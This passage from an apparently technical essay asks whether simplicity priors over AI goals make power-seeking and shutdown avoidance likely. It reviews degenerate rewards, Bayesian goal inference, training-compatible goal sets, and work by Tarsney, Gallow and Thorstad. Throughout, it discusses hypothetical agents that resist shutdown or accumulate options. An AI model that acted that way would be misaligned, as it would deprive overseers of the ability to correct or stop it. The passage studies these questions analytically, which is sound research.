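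Fixed-action rewards are a much bigger problem. Each extra step makes a random policy a third as likely to take action 1 every time, while the description "always take action 1" stays the same length. The reward's weight therefore triples with every step, and after ten steps it is tens of thousands of times that of any other reward in the table. The weight of a reward for following a random list of actions doesn't grow this way, because each extra step also adds log₂ 3 bits to its description, which divides its original weight by 3 and cancels the gain.

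The remedy is to use a simplicity prior for the random policies too. If "always take action 1" has a probability of 1/8 among random policies, the chance of matching an agent that always takes action 1 can't fall below 1/8, however many steps there are. The new weight of the fixed-action reward is then at most (1/8)/(1/8) = 1. This keeps the weight from growing without limit but doesn't exclude the reward, which can still have up to four times the weight of the constant reward. Anyone who uses the formula also has to choose two languages, one for goals and one for policies, or at least defend using the same language for both.

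### Selecting tasks for intelligence tests

Designers of intelligence tests for machines have faced a version of this problem. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) discuss tests that place an agent in randomly generated environments and add up its rewards. With a simplicity prior, the same very simple environments recur. They estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight. Environments with constant rewards are highly probable on many reference machines, and they are useless for a test because every agent gets the same score.

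Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a "non-arbitrary criterion" for excluding such environments. They require that an agent can always affect its future rewards. An environment is "n-actions reward-sensitive" if, after any sequence of actions, there are two ways to continue for at most n steps that lead to different total rewards. This condition is stronger than non-triviality because it also rules out dead ends, where the agent gets the same rewards whatever it does from then on, even if its earlier choices affected them.

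In the four-ending example, the condition excludes every reward that depends only on the state, including "1 in X" and "1 in A", because no action can change such a reward once the agent is in X, A, B or C. A fixed-action reward passes with n = 1 if actions still count in X, because the agent can always choose whether to earn the next reward. The condition therefore removes the agents with goals about outcomes and keeps the agent that only repeats one action.

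If shutdown is permanent and nothing the agent does afterwards affects its reward, the environment has a dead end and the criterion excludes it. We therefore can't use the criterion to find out whether most goals favour avoiding permanent shutdown, because it excludes the environments where that question arises.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that draughts has positions in which every move loses, so the usual scoring is not reward-sensitive. They propose also scoring the moves and positions before the end, so that losing after 45 moves scores higher than losing after 25. That makes sense for a test, but it also rewards the player for lasting longer. If we changed goals in the same way before asking whether they favour survival, part of any preference for survival we found would come from our change.

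They also mention Hibbard's proposal to use only environments above a minimum complexity. Applied to goals, this rule would exclude the shortest programs, whatever they reward. In the worked code, if we keep only the six-bit tables whose shortest code word is longer than four bits, eleven remain. Four favour H, none favours X, and seven are indifferent at the first move, so H's share is 36 per cent, still not a majority. One of the seven, "always 1", survives although it expresses the same preferences as the excluded "always 0".

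Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it isn't clear how to choose the minimum. A more basic objection is that the argument about power rests on the premise that simpler goals are more likely, so its proponents can't reject the simplest goals merely because they are simple.

Hernández-Orallo later replaced the complexity of the task with the complexity of a solution. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines the difficulty of a task as the length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable result. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and a result is acceptable if its expected value is at least 1 − ε, for some tolerance ε. He then gives each level of difficulty a chosen weight, and uses a simplicity prior only to divide that weight among the tasks at that level.

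A task has the lowest possible difficulty if every policy is acceptable, and infinite difficulty if none is. A tester can therefore leave out trivial tasks by avoiding both extremes. But "always 1" and "always 0" are at opposite ends of the scale, although an agent has no reason to behave differently under them. The definition of difficulty separates them because it uses a fixed reward threshold, and adding a constant to a reward can move it across that threshold.

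The method can greatly reduce the weight of easy goals. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be more than enough for a test. Suppose each difficulty from 1 to 200 gets the same weight, and every degenerate reward in some environment has a difficulty of 10 or less, or infinite difficulty. Degenerate rewards then have at most 5 per cent of the weight, however short their programs are. That 5 per cent also includes the easy goals that favour options. The effect on the argument depends on the goals in the other 95 per cent, and their difficulty alone does not determine whether they favour options.

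These criteria do well on two of the tests, because their designers had no stake in claims about power and the rules don't refer to it. But a tester who leaves out an environment is only deciding how to spend limited testing time, so the resulting weights aren't probabilities that an agent has a given goal. To save testing time, Legg and Veness discarded programs that never read the agent's actions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call their restriction "simply a practical thing", and Hernández-Orallo says that whether easy or difficult tasks matter more depends on what the evaluator is interested in.

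### What each rule removes

The exclusion rules that are easiest to defend do not exclude shutdown rewards, but the argument may still hold. In the worked code under average reward, H has a majority once trivial and fixed-action rewards are excluded. This result depends on the restriction to states and on a language that doesn't make shutdown unusually easy to describe.

| Rule | Trivial rewards | Fixed-action rewards | Shutdown rewards | Rewards for states that favour H |
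|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward must rank some policies above others | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| The MEG score of an optimal agent must be above 0 | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Goals must leave out the agent's own actions | keeps | removes | keeps if paid per step | keeps |
| Kosoy's measure must be well above 0 | removes | removes if easy | removes if easy | removes if easy |
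| Kosoy's formula with uniformly random actions | keeps with no gain | raises enormously | raises | raises |
| Rewards must stay sensitive to actions | removes | keeps if actions count after shutdown | removes if shutdown is permanent | removes if there are dead ends |
| The description must exceed a minimum length | removes if short | removes if short | removes if short | removes if short |
| Equal weight for each level of difficulty | removes if the test avoids the extremes | lowers if easy | lowers if easy | lowers if easy |

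## Excluding these rewards by evidence and selection

We could keep degenerate rewards in the prior and let evidence reduce their weight, instead of excluding them by definition. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward function's weight by the probability that an agent with that reward would have behaved as the observed agent did, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This method needs no definition of a goal. It also passes the three tests for ad hoc exclusion, as long as the observed behaviour is not itself a case of gaining options.

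### Evidence from an agent's choices

Suppose that at every step an agent has three actions, exactly one of which is optimal under a rival goal. An agent with the rival goal always takes that action, while an agent that has a constant reward and chooses at random takes it a third of the time. Each matching action therefore triples the odds in favour of the rival, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of evidence. If the constant's description is 30 bits shorter, the constant starts out about a billion times as likely as the rival. It is still more likely after 18 matching actions, but after 19 the rival has gained 30.1 bits and is slightly more likely. After 26, the rival is about 2,400 times as likely as the constant.

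This works only if the rival's description doesn't grow with the data, which rules out rewards that just list the observed actions.

Evidence builds up more slowly if the rival agent makes mistakes or often has more than one good action:

| Rival agent's behaviour | Average evidence per step | Steps needed to cancel 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One optimal action, no mistakes | 1.585 bits | 19 |
| One optimal action, mistakes 10% of the time | 1.016 bits | about 30 |
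| Two equally good actions, no mistakes | 0.585 bits | 52 |

In the four-ending example, an agent that goes to A provides only the 2.17 bits calculated earlier in favour of "1 in A". Every action in A has the same result, so the agent's later actions add no evidence. We would have to watch 14 separate runs from the start to cancel a 30-bit disadvantage.

Fixed-action rewards are easier to refute. If the agent discounts future rewards and can always earn the reward for action 1, a single different action shows that it isn't a strict maximiser of that reward, because it gave up a reward it could have had. But if the agent maximises average reward, any finite number of different actions leaves the average unchanged. And if rewards stop at shutdown, the agent may take a different action to stay running. An agent that makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, split evenly between the other two actions,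 is also harder to rule out, because each departure from action 1 counts against it by only 2.7 bits relative to a constant reward.

The strongest evidence against a per-step shutdown reward is that the agent is still running. If it could have shut down immediately and permanently but didn't, it is not a strict maximiser of that reward. If it had to work to reach the off switch, or expected someone to restart it, its continued operation is much weaker evidence.

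Behaviour in the first thousand steps can't distinguish the rival goal from a hybrid that agrees with it for those steps and is constant afterwards. Only the prior can favour the rival. If specifying the switch at step 1,000 adds 15 bits to the description, the hybrid gets about 1/33,000 of the rival's weight. So the same preference for short descriptions that gives constant goals a large weight also reduces the weight of goals that become constant later.

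### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. A device description states directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve, from which its actions are derived. Each kind has a prior probability of 1/2.

They propose a simplicity prior over all computable input-output rules for devices. They mention the same kind of prior for reward functions, but their experiments use a much smaller set of goals. A system moves around a grid containing four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), and reaching each balloon is one of four equally weighted goals. The devices respond to the type of cell in front of the system and to its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic rules.

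The next table gives their scores for four behaviours. A score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed moves, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

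The direct route to the magenta balloon makes the agent description about 900 times as likely as the device description. Even the roundabout route to the blue balloon is strong evidence of an agent, because few devices would get there at all. For random movement, the device description has a probability of 0.92.

None of the four goals is constant. In this model, an agent with several equally good actions picks among them with equal probability, so a constant reward would give each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. Its score for the random walk would be 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both descriptions in the table. If we added a constant reward as a fifth goal with the same weight as the others, the probability that the random walker is an agent would rise from 8 to about 80 per cent.

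An agent with a constant reward and a device that moves at random behave identically, so no observation could justify classifying a system that moves at random as a device instead of an agent. The same is true of fixed-action rewards, since "always go up" is equally short as a device rule and as a goal. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

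The difficulty becomes general under a simplicity prior over all computable devices, because a device can include an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding no more than the interpreter's length to the description, however long we watch the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, which penalizes the redescription more. They note that everything may then look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalized, and propose a stronger penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

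### When the way of choosing is unknown

The 19-step calculation assumes that an agent with a constant reward chooses at random. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop assumptions of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The planner in their pairs, which turns a reward function into a policy, can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse. The zero-reward pair described earlier is one of three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

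| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follow π, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 |

If π is "always take action 1", the reward in the second row is a fixed-action reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these pairs are simple by starting with the simplest pair that produces π. Running its planner on its reward gives π, so a short piece of code can turn the pair into a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. Adding the zero reward takes very little more code. If these operations lengthen the description by at most c bits, the zero-reward pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that produces π.

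Evidence can't remove the zero-reward pair. This pair predicts the same actions as the pair we built it from, so each observation multiplies both weights by the same factor. If c is 20, the zero-reward pair keeps at least about a millionth of the simplest pair's weight, however many steps we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so the observer can't learn anything more by watching the agent.

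The same method produces a pair with the opposite reward. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. A simplicity prior therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent that wants to avoid shutdown from one that wants to be shut down but plans against that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify each human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument doesn't carry over well to an artificial agent that competently maximises a simple reward. The true description of that agent may be as short as any other, in which case the degenerate pairs would be only about equally simple.

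Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting computing time adds almost nothing to the complexity of the zero-reward pair, because its planner never examines the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in one part, so either limit still allows some of these pairs. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines the zero reward in half of the states with the action-matching reward in the other half could still meet this requirement.

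They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about what other people want.

Assuming that the agent maximises its reward and breaks ties at random would be enough for the 19-step calculation. The argument that simple goals favour power already assumes maximisation, but not random tie-breaking. The calculation needs this second assumption because an agent with a constant reward could otherwise behave exactly like one that wants A.

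Without this assumption, an agent with a constant reward may also be dangerous. A zero-reward agent whose planner gains options in every situation is just as dangerous as one whose reward leads it to gain them. We can then no longer infer the weight of harmless behaviour from the weight of constant rewards.

### Selection by designers

Designers discard systems that do nothing useful, and this selection has the same effect as evidence. If a test requires 19 specific choices, each among three actions, an agent choosing at random passes with probability 3^−19, or about one in 1.16 billion. A test that random behaviour passes one time in ten provides only 3.3 bits of evidence against constant rewards.

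Whether selection excludes the other degenerate rewards depends on the test. An agent with a fixed-action reward passes if repeating one action completes the task. An agent with a shutdown reward fails if it can switch itself off at the start, but it can pass if the off switch is out of reach during the test or if it reaches the switch by doing the task. Selection can also remove goals that favour keeping options open, since designers who see a system hoarding resources may well discard it.

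An online essay, *Against Instrumental Convergence*, argues that selection does little to make power-seeking likely, because most possible minds probably have only the properties for which we select them. If we search for minds that can run a paperclip factory, we will find minds that run one just well enough to pass the test. Some may go on to fill the universe with paperclips, but others will shut down when they have finished, run an empty loop or write bad fan fiction. The essay concludes that random searches are relatively safe, but admits that its claims about possible minds are untested.

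One commenter objected that a "random program" means nothing without a probability distribution. The essay's author then proposed one that weights programs by their length, discards those that fail a test and rescales the rest. This is a simplicity prior conditioned on passing the test, and it doesn't clearly support the essay.

To see why, suppose the shortest program that passes the test pursues some goal without limit. A program that pursues the same goal during the test and then does something else needs b extra bits for the switch, plus a description of what it does next. The weights of these descriptions add up to at most 1, as with the descriptions of rearrangements, so all such programs together have at most 2^−b times the weight of the original. If b is 10, these infinitely many programs together have less than a thousandth of the original's weight.

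The essay's argument is stronger if a short program passes the test without pursuing any goal. Its example of a test is classifying a set of cat pictures, which a program could do without planning. But the essay also acknowledges that simple utility maximisers might be the smallest minds that pass our tests. Which kind of program is shorter depends on the test, and nobody in the discussion tried to measure it.

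Another commenter argued that a program doesn't need an explicit utility function to seek power. Reasoning backwards from a desired outcome to the steps that lead there may be enough. Such reasoning is useful for many tasks, so selection would often favour it, and a program that reasons this way might discover that power makes many outcomes available. The author replied that a chess program can plan this way while considering only chess moves. A third participant answered that the chess program would still favour subplans that are useful across many chess plans, and that the danger comes from systems that plan about the natural world.

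The author accepted that if training sometimes switches the agent off, and this earns 0, it will produce an agent that resists shutdown. Otherwise the author thought resistance unlikely, because agents often fail to learn even what their trainers want. A critic replied that nobody can guarantee that the agent won't be switched off in training. If the agent never faces shutdown in training, selection doesn't act directly on its response to shutdown, which then depends on which of the remaining goals the agent has.

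### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that an agent has learned a goal from its training-compatible goal set, which contains the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid doing so. They conclude that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad lists their result among the theorems that build on Turner and colleagues' model.

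The four-ending example shows how conditioning on training affects degenerate rewards. Suppose trainers start the agent several times at H, from which it can't reach X, and it goes to A every time. They then place it at the start, where X is available. If the rewards of the four endings are independent and continuous, learning that A is the best of A, B and C doesn't change the probability that X is better than all three, so H is still best with probability 3/4.

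With a simplicity prior, training can change the answer a lot. The next table uses the worked code with average reward. It assumes that the agent chooses at random between equally good endings and that the trainers record only which ending it reaches.

| Training runs, all ending in A | Favours H | Favours X | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 29.7% | 7.8% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 49.0% | 4.9% | 46.1% |
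| 3 | 66.2% | 2.3% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 0.3% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 83.3% | less than 0.1% | 16.7% |

One run has no effect because the code treats A, B and C alike, and the agent had to go to one of them. Repeated runs to A count against constant rewards. They also count against the shutdown reward, because an agent that cares only about X has no reason to prefer A when it can't reach X. Almost all of the remaining indifferent share comes from "1 in X and A, otherwise 0".

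This result depends on penalising goals that leave the training behaviour to chance. If we instead keep every goal for which going to A was optimal, including ties, and leave their relative weights unchanged, then constants, fixed-action rewards and the shutdown reward all survive. H has 8/50 (16 per cent) of the remaining weight, X has 5/50 (10 per cent), and the other 74 per cent is indifferent. Selecting for compatibility alone therefore makes the case for H weaker than it was before training.

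A goal that ranks shutdown highest can still pass the stricter test if it also ranks A above B and C. The worked code includes no such goal because its rewards are only 0 or 1. If rewards can be 0, 1 or 2, 15 of the 81 tables make A the only best ending beyond H. H is better than X in nine of these, equal in five, and worse in one, which gives 2 in X, 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. An agent with this last goal would always go to A in training and shut down at the first opportunity afterwards.

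A pure shutdown goal can also survive training if completing the task leads to shutdown. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the exit of a maze. "Reach the exit" and "end the episode" then reward the same moves, so no number of training runs can distinguish them. If "end the episode" takes five bits fewer to describe, it stays 32 times as likely as "reach the exit". Goldstein and Robinson's proposal depends on a similar overlap, since their agent works to get access to the off switch.

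Once we condition on training, the claim is that among simple goals that would also have produced the training behaviour, most of the weight belongs to those that favour keeping options open. This claim is more useful than one about simple goals in general for predicting what a particular system will do, but it can change from one training process to another. It can also become circular. If designers keep only systems that stay running for a long time despite many chances to stop, most of the remaining systems will avoid shutdown because they were selected for doing so.

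### Predicting power from a distribution over goals

Three philosophers have examined whether a distribution over goals can support predictions about power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. He treats these numbers as random and independent, each distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If she has n acts whose outcomes don't overlap, she chooses each with probability at least 1/2^(n−1).

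Gallow does find some biases. If the numbers follow the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. For example, if one act guarantees outcome P, another guarantees Q, and a third leads to R or S with equal probability, we calculate that she chooses each certain act about 34.8 per cent of the time and the gamble 30.4 per cent. The gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be extremely high. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. The latter resembles the preference for H over X, but Gallow stresses that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival or power. Protecting the life of a disruptive agent might leave more to chance than ending it.

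He concludes that these biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly. He also sets aside the possibility that training makes some desires more likely than others, though he calls this a fair concern. We therefore can't infer from his results what to expect after training.

Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. His distribution over utility functions has to meet three conditions instead:

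- It is symmetric, so swapping which outcomes get which values doesn't change the probabilities.
- It is regular, so every set of utility functions with nonzero volume has a positive probability.
- It gives constant utility functions a total probability of zero, because in his view a system with such a function has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent.

A simplicity prior fails all three conditions. Shutdown may have a shorter description than other outcomes. The prior gives no weight to uncomputable functions, even though they fill the whole volume, and it gives positive weight to constants. Ruling out constants, by definition or by evidence, fixes only the last problem.

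One of Tarsney's results still holds. It represents each position an agent could be in by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position's set lies entirely inside another's, with room to spare in every direction, every agent with a nonconstant utility function prefers the larger set, because it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This holds for each such function separately, so it doesn't matter how the prior weights them. Even an agent that values only X prefers the larger set, because it can make X more likely.

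An agent at H can't bring about X, so the choice between H and X is not of this kind. The set of outcomes available at H contains a copy of the set available at X only if we rename the outcomes. Tarsney shows that in such cases a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but the proof uses symmetry, which a simplicity prior lacks.

Tarsney suggests that survival usually gives an agent a larger set of possible outcomes, because a surviving agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, though he acknowledges that this involves some idealisation. The argument fails for an agent that values being off, because running and doing nothing is a different outcome from being off. A surviving agent can reach that outcome only if it can still shut down later, and if it discounts future rewards, it would lose reward by waiting.

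He also shows that some choices depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only X expects a reward of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second, while an agent that likes only A expects 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The rewards "1 everywhere except X" and "1 in A" both have very short descriptions, so we can't infer which kind of power an agent prefers from the fact that its goal is simple.

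A critic could object that these results hold only because Tarsney defines power in a way that guarantees them. Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney replies that the results still have consequences, because an agent that prefers a larger set may take risks or make sacrifices to get it. He also thinks a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real agents' goals are random, so his theorems don't establish that probability.

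Thorstad's objection applies to any attempt to get such a probability by counting rearranged goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had those values reversed, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime but hardly changes how likely the person is to become a criminal. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent with even an imperfect capacity for moral learning could be just as unlikely to acquire rearranged values.

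The training-compatible goal set is the best reply. It replaces arbitrary rearrangements with goals that fit what happened in training, so it comes closer to listing the goals the agent could have had. But a goal can fit the training data and still be an unlikely result of training. Thorstad's point about learning concerns how likely each goal is, so answering it requires evidence about which goals training tends to produce when several fit the data equally well.

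Thorstad also points out that agents can care about several things at once. Money would help with many of his projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A simplicity prior gives little weight to such a mixture of values, since each value makes the description longer. If training produces agents with many values, the prior describes them poorly even after degenerate rewards have lost their weight.
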